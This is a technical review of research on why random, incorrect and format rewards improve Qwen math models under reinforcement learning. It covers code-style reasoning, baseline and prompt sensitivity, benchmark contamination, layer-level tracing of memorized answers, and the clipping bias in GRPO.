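On average, switching from plain language to code accounts for 58.3% of the gain. The share ranges from 25% with ground-truth rewards to 82% with random ones. With ground-truth rewards, the largest contribution came from problems that the model answered in plain language both before and after training.

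For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the switch to code accounts for 78.7% of an average gain of 28.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the switch from code to language accounts for 93.9% of an average gain of 30.6 points in the runs that changed the model's style. Each model switched to the style in which it was already more accurate.

### How much a change of style can explain

These percentages credit the switch with everything that improved on the problems that switched. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, separates the change of style from other improvements. Suppose random rewards changed only how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code, and each style stayed as accurate as it was before training. With code in 95.6% of answers, the score would be

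$$0.956\times 60.9\%+0.044\times 28.0\%\approx 59.5\%$$

This is about 10 points above the starting score, but the model gained 21.4 points. Even if every answer contained code, the score would be 60.9%, below the 70.8% at the end of the run. Using code more often, without any change in the accuracy of code answers, therefore can't account for the whole gain.

Some of the rest of the gain came from more accurate plain-language answers. On the 33 problems that the model answered in plain language both before training and at step 150 with random rewards, correct answers rose from 15 to 31. Across all plain-language answers, accuracy rose from 28% to 80% (72 of 90), while the accuracy of answers with code barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.7%. The 52-point rise overstates the improvement, because the 90 problems answered in plain language after training were easier than the average problem the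 model had answered that way before. Even so, the model improved on those same 90 problems, from 49 correct answers to 72.

The pattern holds for all five rewards. On problems the model answered in plain language both before and after training, its accuracy rose from between 28% and 57% to between 83% and 94%, depending on the reward. Random rewards can't have taught the model the mathematics for these problems, so many of its original failures probably had a cause other than not knowing the mathematics. Random rewards also improved plain-language answers on far fewer problems than correct rewards did, but the fact that they improved them at all weakens the argument that such improvement under correct rewards is a sign of real learning.

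The calculation may understate the effect of style, because it assumes that the model solves problems that switch to code at the same rate as those it already answered with code. In the random run, the model solved 69% of the problems that switched, compared with 61% of those it originally answered with code. A better way to measure the effect is to change the style directly.

### Forcing the model to write Python

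Shao and colleagues made each untrained model begin its answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." Its effect on MATH-500 accuracy was:

| Model | Change in points | Python opening | Normal opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
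| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding one sentence to the prompt produced almost the same gain as 150 steps of training on random rewards. This is good evidence that code can matter. The sentence probably doesn't help models in general, since it lowered Llama's scores. The 10-point gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B fits the explanation less well, because that model never wrote code unprompted. It may simply have given more readable answers.

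However, meaningless placeholder text in the prompt helped the same 7B model even more than the Python sentence did. A model this sensitive to its prompt might gain from a new opening for several reasons, so the result does not isolate the effect of code.

Shao and colleagues also trained models on a "Python reward", which gives 1 to any response containing the string "python" and 0 to the rest. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, while the other models improved little. Like the forced opening, this reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so the gains are evidence that writing code helped raise accuracy.

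The Python reward's failures on other models are less informative. If a model never writes "python", all of its responses receive 0, so training has no differences in reward to learn from. The reward therefore can't show whether code would help such a model. The forced opening tests this, and it made both Llama models much worse.

### Forbidding Python

If spurious rewards work by increasing the use of code, they should stop working when code earns nothing. Shao and colleagues combined three of their rewards with a ban, so that a response received 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results over about 60 steps were mixed:

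| Reward with the ban on Python | Effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Format | no longer improved the model |
| Incorrect label | as large a gain on MATH-500 as without the ban; smaller gains on AMC and AIME |
| Ground truth | still improved the model |

The format result is the clearest support for the code explanation, because the model gained nothing from learning to box its answers once it could not earn the reward with code. But the incorrect-label result is equally clear evidence that code is not the full explanation, since deliberately wrong labels improved the MATH-500 score just as much when the reward discouraged Python. Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect-label reward also brings out other useful habits, such as less repetition. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B followed the same overall pattern.

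Banning Python often helped the models that were less accurate with code. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had lost accuracy under plain format and incorrect-label rewards, gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when the same rewards excluded Python. So an uninformative reward can improve a non-Qwen model if it also discourages a bad habit, but the reward's designer has to know which habit is bad and build that knowledge into the ban. The ban made little difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Shao and colleagues conjecture that this model is better at code than Qwen2.5-7B. A simpler possibility is that it does not write Python, so the ban has no effect on it.

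The June preprint reports no run that combines the Python ban with the random reward, the reward that most needs explaining. Such a run would also be hard to interpret because the reward would depend on the text. A response with Python would always receive 0, while any other response would have an even chance of receiving 1. The evidence that code drives the random-reward gain therefore consists of the counts above, the forced opening, the Python reward, and experiments on clipping that address why random rewards would favor code.

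Gains without code also appear outside mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?*, spurious rewards improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of logic puzzle. The model almost never wrote code on these puzzles before or after training, so greater use of Python does not explain the gains.

### Rewarding answers that do not repeat

Shao and colleagues describe code-style reasoning as a case study rather than a complete explanation, and they also tested the effect of discouraging repetition. Qwen2.5-Math models get stuck repeating text more often than Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models do. The researchers trained models with a "no-repetition reward", which gave 0 to any response that repeated a string more than ten times and 1 to every other response. This training improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models improved little or got worse.

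This result makes it harder to attribute the gains to code reasoning, because answers with code often avoid repetition. Writing Python may help partly because the model finishes its answer, and a reward against repetition may also encourage Python. The experiments do not separate the effect of writing code from the effect of avoiding repetition.

Repetition could also explain why plain-language answers improved so much under every reward. A response that repeats itself until it hits the length limit never gives a boxed answer, so it scores zero even if the mathematics before the repetition was correct. Training that only stopped the repetition would raise the score on problems the model could already solve.

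## The first objection: low baselines and sensitive prompts

All the gains reported so far for Qwen2.5-Math-7B start from a score of 49.4% before training. If the untrained model loses points because it repeats itself or puts its answer where the checker can't find it, a better test setup might recover those points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). Their audit covers seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, Wang and colleagues' paper on training with one example, and three papers that reward a model for being confident.

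### The audit of seven papers

Chandak and colleagues compared the starting score in each paper with the same model's score in its developer's report or in a standardized evaluation. They did not retest the models. Where a paper described its test settings, they tried to guess what had gone wrong. They concluded that most of the papers understated the starting score, and that in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does in a proper evaluation.

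They argue that researchers could get the same improvement by fixing the test. The fixes they list are a suitable answer format, better answer extraction, the recommended sampling temperature, the same output limit for all models, and few-shot prompting (showing the model some worked examples before the question).

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they used a score of 64.3% from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu also co-wrote. That is 14.9 points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*, or about 70% of the gain from random rewards.

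The papers on confidence rewards train a model on a measure of its own certainty, without an answer key. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarizes the audit's objections to them:

| Paper or method | What training encourages | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* | low entropy, meaning less spread-out predictions | the untrained model failed to follow the answer format of GSM8K, a set of school word problems; with boxed answers it beats the trained model |
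| INTUITOR | a high self-certainty score | the trained model does not beat the untrained model's official few-shot score |
| *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | low entropy | a very low sampling temperature reduced the starting score |

This secondhand summary gives no MATH-500 scores for the three papers, so it is weak evidence about how much of their gains would remain if measured against a better baseline.

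### A standardized test

In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues showed how much math scores depend on the way researchers run the test. Repeating a test with a different random seed, which changes the tokens the model samples, could change a score on AIME 2024 by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature could change it by a similar amount. Running a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different computers changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

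To make scores comparable, they ran every model with the same software on the same type of GPU. They averaged results over ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for MATH-500. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and then kept them fixed across tests. Qwen2.5-Math models could write up to 4,096 tokens, and most others up to 32,768, so that fewer answers would be cut short. The checker compared mathematical expressions instead of requiring identical text.

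Four of the untrained models also appear in *Spurious Rewards*:

| Untrained model | MATH-500 in *Spurious Rewards* | MATH-500, standardized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% | +14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 51.7% | +15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 64.6% | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 3.3% | +0.3 |

Some earlier results look weaker against the higher baselines. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on one example, it reached 54.8%, almost ten points below the untrained model's standardized score. Wang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 73.6% by training it on their best single problem. Measured from the standardized baseline of 51.7%, the gain would be about 22 points instead of nearly 38. But that baseline is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points across seeds.

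Reinforcement learning still helped in the standardized test. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had trained with ordinary correctness rewards scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, 12 to 15 points above the untrained model. On AIME 2025 they scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, compared with 8.7% for the untrained model, so the improvement didn't carry over to newer questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test any model trained on spurious rewards.

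### Which baseline is right?

A reader of the audit questioned the figure of 64.3%, because Alibaba's own paper reports only 55.4% for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even with four worked examples in the prompt. The three critics replied that Alibaba had used the full MATH test set, so its score was not comparable with scores on MATH-500. They added that two other training projects, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, had reported 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500.

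The choice of test set probably doesn't explain the whole nine-point difference. MATH-500 is a subset of the full test, and if it is representative, a difference that large is about four standard errors, so test settings must account for much of it. It seems better to treat 64.3% as a score the untrained model can reach with good settings than as its one true score.

The same reader raised a more serious problem, which is that the audit compares an untrained model's score from one setup with a trained model's score from another. A better setup might raise both scores by 15 points and leave the gain unchanged. The critics agreed that researchers should ideally retest both models in the same way, but said that as far as they knew, the research teams had not released their trained models. (In June, the Spurious Rewards team linked to models in its follow-up post.) The reader concluded that the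 papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims, not that the claims were wrong.

However, the better setup is unlikely to raise both models' scores equally. The model trained on correct answers scored 78.5% in the original setup. Adding 14.9 points would bring it to 93.4%, far above the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own fully trained version. The better setup therefore probably helps the untrained model more than the trained one, as the critics assumed.

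### Five prompts, one of them meaningless

Shao and colleagues investigated the problem themselves in the June preprint by testing untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts and recording how often the checker could extract an answer. The last column below is the share of readable answers minus accuracy.

| Prompt | Content | Accuracy | Readable answers | Readable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
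| Qwen default | asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, before the question | 49.4% | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| Math Problem | puts the words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 16.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | makes the same request as the default, but after the question | 63.2% | 85.4% | 22.2% |
| Sober | adds detailed instructions about the final line to the default | 61.6% | 93.1% | 31.5% |
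| Lorem ipsum | puts placeholder Latin before the question and gives no instructions | 68.8% | 84.1% | 15.3% |

The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt contains the same request as the default one, but puts it at the end of the question rather than in the system prompt (a message that precedes the user's). "You are a helpful Assistant." takes its place there. These two changes raised the score by 13.8 points, though neither seems likely to make a model better at mathematics.

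The "Sober" prompt, from Hochlehnert and colleagues, by itself raised the score from 49.4% to 61.6%, which is 12.2 of the 14.9 points between the two baselines. The prompt therefore accounts for most of the disagreement about this model's starting score, leaving only 2.7 points to attribute to temperature, answer extraction and output length.

Shao and colleagues generated a passage of lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text, about as long as the Sober prompt. It produced the highest score of the five prompts. Its gain of 19.4 points is only two points less than the gain from 300 steps of training on random rewards. That difference is ten questions on MATH-500, too few to separate the results reliably.

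Shao and colleagues report that randomly chosen prompts do not always help, which suggests that they tried others. If so, the 68.8% score may partly reflect picking a lucky prompt on the same questions used to score it. The result is still good evidence that the untrained model could solve many more of these problems than its default score implied.

### More than readable answers

Better answer formatting can explain at most about a quarter of the 19.4-point gain from the default prompt to the Lorem ipsum prompt, although Wang and colleagues found that much of their gain came from format fixing. The share of readable answers rose by only 5.2 points, so even if all the extra answers were correct, most of the gain must come from getting more of the readable answers right. The share of readable but wrong answers fell from 29.5% to 15.3%.

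The results with the other prompts are consistent with this. The Math Problem prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default prompt, but accuracy was 6.4 points higher. The Sober prompt produced the most readable answers but only the third-best accuracy. The model also boxed most of its answers with a Latin prompt that never mentioned a box, so it doesn't depend on being told the format.

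Format still affects the score. With the default prompt, the checker could not read 21.1% of the answers. If those answers had been readable and as accurate as the others, the score would have been 62.6%, about 13 points higher. The actual loss from formatting was probably smaller, because a response without a readable answer is more likely to contain mathematical errors.

Responses that repeat endlessly and never give an answer already count as unreadable, so they can't explain the remaining difference between the default and Lorem ipsum prompts. Lorem ipsum may have led the model to write more Python, but Shao and colleagues do not report code use for each prompt. The placeholder text may also have helped the model recall memorized test problems, a concern that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines.

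### Training from a higher start

If training only corrects for a bad prompt, it should raise scores less when the prompt is good. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ground-truth, format and random rewards under each of the five prompts, using the same prompt for training and testing. The scores before and after training therefore come from the same setup, which meets part of the reader's demand.

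The models started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% with the default, Math Problem and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, and reached similar scores after training. Shao and colleagues conclude that their results are robust to the choice of prompt. This fits the final scores but not the gains, because a run that starts 13.8 points higher and ends at about the same score gains about 13.8 points less.

They conjecture that a prompt can bring out some of the behaviors that training easily brings out, and that training can add others. The similar endpoints are consistent with this. A model that has already gained from a better prompt gains less from training, so the two gains must overlap.

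The length of training also matters. After 150 steps of random rewards with the default prompt, the model reached only 65.0%. That is less than two points above the untrained model's score with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, and below its score with Lorem ipsum.

### How much of the gain remains

A rough estimate keeps the final scores from the original 300-step runs and changes only the starting score:

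| Reward | Final score | Gain over 49.4% (default prompt) | Gain over 64.3% (standardized) | Gain over 68.8% (Lorem ipsum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +9.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 | +7.7 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +4.7 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | +2.0 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

The figures in the last two columns are probably too low, because the trained models might also do somewhat better with a different prompt or better settings. Even so, a user could have had a large part of the random-reward gain without training.

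A higher baseline also shrinks the random reward's gain relative to the ground-truth gain, from 74% with a baseline of 49.4% to 46% with a baseline of 64.3%. A better prompt for the untrained model doesn't change the 7.7-point difference between the two final scores.

The objection explains why Qwen2.5-Math-7B had so much room to improve, but not how random rewards could improve it. The prompt stayed the same throughout the main experiment, yet training with random rewards raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 70.8%. Something in the training must have made the model more likely to give the answers that a better prompt brings out.

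A low starting score is also not enough to make spurious rewards work. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% in Shao and colleagues' tests and at 48.6% in Zuo and colleagues', so it too seems to have had room to gain from a better setup. Training with random, format and incorrect-label rewards did not produce those gains.

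## The second objection: memorized test problems

A better prompt can elicit correct answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B misses with the default one, and some of those answers may be memorized. The problems in MATH-500 have been public since 2021, and online code repositories hold benchmark problems with their official solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a July 2025 paper by a team centred on Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that Qwen's pretraining data included test problems. The team considers this contamination the main reason random and wrong rewards raise Qwen's scores. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2026 at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26.

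The Fudan team first repeated the original experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the same pattern. The team also tested the untrained Qwen model without its chat template, the markup that presents a question as a user's message. Removing the template raised accuracy from 50.6% to 72.2%, slightly above the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached after 300 steps of random rewards. So the untrained model could already answer about as many of the problems as the trained one, and the dispute is about whether it worked out the answers or reproduced memorized ones.

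### Completing a question from its opening words

The Fudan team tested for memorization by giving the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and letting it continue the text. They counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers n > 1 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question and reached the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

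The results with 60% of each problem were as follows:

| Test | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Qwen2.5-7B | Completed by Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% | 53.60% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0% | 43.37% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0% | 13.33% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0% | 2.94% |
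| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.00% |

Reproducing the wording of a question takes little mathematical skill, so the contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama on MATH-500 is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included many of these problems. Qwen completed no problems from AIME 2025 or the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which are both newer than the model. But it also completed only one of the 272 problems in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022, so a benchmark's age is not the only factor.

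The results with 60% of the problem text are better evidence of memorization than those with 80%, because short endings are sometimes easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama-3.1-8B completed three, although both models predate the exam.

The newer Qwen3 models also recall MATH-500 problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, the 4B, 8B and 14B base models completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the problems. The versions that Alibaba trained further completed only 5% to 7%, so a model can score low on this test after further training even if its base model was trained on the problems.

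Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than twice as many MATH-500 problems from memory as Qwen2.5-7B, and only the math model clearly gained from random rewards. This fits the contamination account, but the math model also had much more mathematical training, which could affect both its recall and its response to random rewards.

### Remembered questions and remembered answers

A model can memorize a question without memorizing its answer. When given the first 80% of each AIME 2024 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 17 of the 30 questions but gave only four correct answers. It also gave four correct answers when given the whole question.

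The comparison of answers with Llama is less convincing than the comparison of wording, because Llama-3.1-8B did poorly even on complete problems. It solved 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of the text and only 1.6% from the full text in the same setup. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% on complete problems to 15.0% on shortened ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

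Some of Qwen's continuations are hard to explain without memorization. One AIME 2024 problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) satisfy two equations. Given only the opening words, Qwen2.5-Math-7B filled in both equations, including the constant 6,000,000. It then proposed a Python search over possible values and gave the output as 601, which is correct. The model had no interpreter to run the search, which would cover about 45,000 combinations because the first equation makes the three numbers add up to 300. This also matters for the code explanation, because a program output that the model appears to predict may sometimes be a remembered answer.

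Contamination alone does not explain why training raises the score, since any memorized answers were already in the model before training. The chat template may be part of the explanation. Given 60% of each problem's text, the untrained model answered 20.2% of the MATH-500 problems with the template and 53.6% without it. If the template interferes with recall, training with the template could restore recall. This evidence is indirect, because a model may reply to a fragment in a chat message rather than continue it.

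### Newly generated arithmetic

The Fudan team reasoned that if Qwen's mathematical ability made spurious rewards work, they should also work on problems the model had never seen. It wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates such problems. The program starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with *i* operations, it takes two shorter expressions with *i* − 1 operations between them and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The team generated 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 operations. One problem with five operations is

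$$18^2/\frac{34}{8}+\frac{89}{4}-\frac{49}{9}\times\frac{56}{4}+62^2$$

and its answer is 3866.26307189542. Answers with this many decimals would rarely earn a reward under an all-or-nothing rule, so the correct reward gives partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, it is

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},1\right)$$

The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the size of the true value. In the example, an answer of 3866 scores 0.87. An answer of 3900 still scores 0.50, because it is off by more than 1 but by less than 1% of the true value.

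The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on problems with five and ten operations, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing each time. An inverted reward, equal to 1 minus the correct one, joined the rewards from the earlier experiments. The paper presents the results as curves over 300 training steps and does not print final scores:

| Reward | Result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
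| Correct | rose steadily, past the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model |
| Random (two runs) | unstable, with no reliable gain |
| Incorrect label | stayed near the starting level or gained slightly and unsteadily |
| Inverted | fell rapidly |

The small gains from random and incorrect-label rewards on the five-operation problems faded on the ten-operation ones. The Fudan team attributes these gains to the model learning the answer format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the ten-operation problems, did not exceed its own best-of-16 score even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards pushed it below its starting level.

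### Is arithmetic a fair substitute?

The Fudan team concludes from these results that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains. That follows only if there is no other explanation, but random rewards might instead strengthen a habit that helps on MATH-500 but not on long arithmetic.

Code-style reasoning could be such a habit. On an algebra or counting problem, writing a program can help the model set out a method. In a RandomCalculation problem, the expression already specifies the method, and the hard part is calculating many digits correctly. If the model writes a Python program but has no interpreter to run it, it still has to predict the same digits. The new task therefore removes much of the habit's benefit as well as the leaked answers.

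RandomCalculation may also leave less to gain from formatting, because every question includes a request for a boxed final value. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, which helped the untrained model on MATH-500, also puts this request in the question.

The rewards changed along with the problems. The correct reward became more informative, because it now depended on how close each answer was to the correct one. The incorrect-label reward probably became less informative. Two wrong answers to a ten-operation problem will rarely agree to many decimals, so many groups would have no training signal.

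The experiment is good evidence that correct rewards can improve multi-step arithmetic where random rewards do not. It is weaker evidence about what caused the gains on MATH-500. A closer test would use new problems of the same type and difficulty as MATH-500. The gains fade on AIME 2025, which suggests memorization, but that exam has few questions and is much harder than MATH-500.

The Fudan team also compared the model's responses before and after training using ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between texts on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.601 on MATH-500 but about 0.25 on either set of arithmetic problems. The team takes the high overlap as a sign of recall. But correct rewards produced a similar contrast, with 0.555 on MATH-500 and at most 0.225 on arithmetic. Long calculations would overlap less in any case, since one changed digit alters every later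 line.

The team also found that the model assigned high probability to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, both before and after training with random rewards. These high probabilities could come from memorization, but they could also occur because the problems are easy.

### Changed numbers and nonsense problems

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem are changed, as Interconnects also reports. A model that only looked up stored answers should fail on the changed problems, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B must calculate at least some of its answers.

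Even so, the model's performance may still depend on its exposure to the tests. Lambert suspects that its training included MATH questions with altered numbers. If so, the model could have learned a procedure for each familiar type of question, which would work with new numbers but might fail when the wording changes. That would fit the base-six example, in which rewording the question stopped the model from writing code. A random reward could strengthen such procedures without teaching any mathematics. RandomCalculation can't test for this because its problems share neither answers nor wording with the benchmarks.

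The training problems could also be contaminated. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have reported contamination of Qwen2.5-Math only in test sets. They believe the DeepScaleR training problems are clean, because none of the collections behind DeepScaleR appear among the model's listed training sources. But two of those collections are AMC and AIME, and the Fudan team showed that the model can recite problems from both competitions, so a collection's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it.

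*Probe with Participation Trophies* reports training a version of OLMo 2 with coin-flip rewards and no actual problems. The prompts were strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a math problem. The two conditions led to sharply different results, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. The instruction was the only meaningful part of the input, so it can apparently influence what random rewards strengthen even when there is no problem to remember. Memory of the test problems could still affect the final score.

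### Tracing memorized answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers in the internal computations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. Their main sample consists of problems that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, which they call "leaked". This definition assumes much of what they set out to show, because a problem counts as leaked even if the model's answer improved for a reason other than memorization.

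Part of their evidence comes from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model. When Qwen was trained with incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as a shortcut from question to answer that strengthens while general language modeling gets worse. They measured this during training with incorrect labels, so it is less direct evidence about coin-flip rewards.

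Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers, each with an MLP block, a component that researchers often regard as a store of factual knowledge. The team copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one and measured how many correct answers this recovered. Recovery was high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They propose that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of an answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

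To test this, they returned some of the trained model's MLP blocks to their original weights. Accuracy on the "leaked" problems changed as follows:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500. Accuracy barely changed on problems that the model had solved both before and after training, and it stayed at 70% on the corresponding LiveMathBench sample. These results suggest that the layers contribute to the gains.

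But the untrained model's score of 78% is odd, because the sample is supposed to contain problems it got wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute the score to contamination from before training. The score also means that many of these answers depend on the test conditions, as we would expect if the baseline objection is right.

Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated and report that the model got better at completing the test's problems after training. But the Fudan team found that the untrained model recalled almost none of them. If the test is not contaminated, sensitivity to layers 18–20 is not specific to memorized answers.

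The individual examples are mixed too. Yan and colleagues' main example of retrieval is a problem in which −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 becomes a < x < b and the model has to find a + b, but both the successful and the failed attempt look like ordinary calculation. In the successful attempt, the model correctly derived −1 < x < 5 and added the bounds to get 4. In the failed attempt, the model wrote a Python program that didn't add 1 to the upper bound, then correctly predicted that the program would print 3.

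Another example looks much more like recall. Yan and colleagues amplified selected neurons in the model and gave it an infinite series of Fibonacci fractions to sum. The correct answer is 2. The model output partial sums that climbed past 2.5, then stated that they were approaching 2, so the correct answer can't have come from those sums.

Rescaling neurons in layer 18 had a modest effect across the contaminated tests. Suppressing them lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Yan and colleagues chose these neurons partly because they promote the correct answer's tokens, so rescaling them would probably have some effect in this direction even without memorization. On LiveMathBench, however, the researchers found no systematic effect.

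Their most selective test uses a detector at layer 19, trained to separate "leaked" problems from those the model had always solved. When the detector's score for a prompt is high enough, the procedure halves the activity of 50 selected neurons. The detector responded to 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had learned to solve, and to none of the problems from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The intervention made 19 of the 128 correct answers (about 15%) wrong. The other 109 stayed correct, although halving the neurons' activity may not remove a memory completely.

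## The first explanation: clipping favors what the model already does

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already write Python, recite some test problems and finish its solutions. Random rewards can't distinguish these behaviors from others, and without clipping their average effect on the weights is zero. Shao and colleagues therefore examine the clip term, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. They derive an effect of clipping that remains when rewards are random, and conjecture that it favors habits from pretraining. The conjecture requires several steps beyond the derivation.

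### How clipping makes the average gradient non-zero

Consider one token in one rollout. The rollout has advantage $A$, and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the objective. Suppose first that $A$ is positive. It then factors out, leaving $A\cdot\min(\rho,\text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon))$. As long as $\rho$ is below $1+\varepsilon$, the minimum is $\rho$ itself and the gradient is $A\nabla_\theta\rho$. Above $1+\varepsilon$, the minimum is a constant and the gradient is zero.

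If $A$ is negative, factoring it out turns the minimum into a maximum, $A\cdot\max(\rho,\text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon))$. This is constant when $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$, so the gradient there is zero. Above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient is again $A\nabla_\theta\rho$.

The June preprint has a misprint in the formula that combines these results. For negative advantages, it gives the condition $\rho<1-\varepsilon$ twice, once with a gradient of zero and once with $A\nabla_\theta\rho$. The condition for $A\nabla_\theta\rho$ should be $\rho>1-\varepsilon$. The lines before and after the formula use the correct condition, so the misprint doesn't affect the result.

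Now let a coin decide the rewards. The average advantage is zero, so the positive and negative parts have the same size:

$$\mu=P(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid A>0]=-P(A<0)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid A<0]$$

For a fair coin and four rollouts, $\mu$ is about 0.40, and for the 16 rollouts that Shao and colleagues used it is about 0.48. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the average gradient depends on where the ratio is:

| Ratio $\rho$ | Gradient if $A>0$ | Gradient if $A<0$ | Average over coin flips |
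|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | $A\nabla_\theta\rho$ | 0 | $+\mu\nabla_\theta\rho$ |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | $A\nabla_\theta\rho$ | $A\nabla_\theta\rho$ | 0 |
| above 1.2 | 0 | $A\nabla_\theta\rho$ | $-\mu\nabla_\theta\rho$ |

Suppose a token had probability 0.50 at sampling time and has since risen to 0.62, a ratio of 1.24. A lucky flip no longer affects the token, but an unlucky one still lowers its probability. On average, then, the flips push the probability down, even though they are unrelated to the text. Shao and colleagues call this average push the clipping bias.

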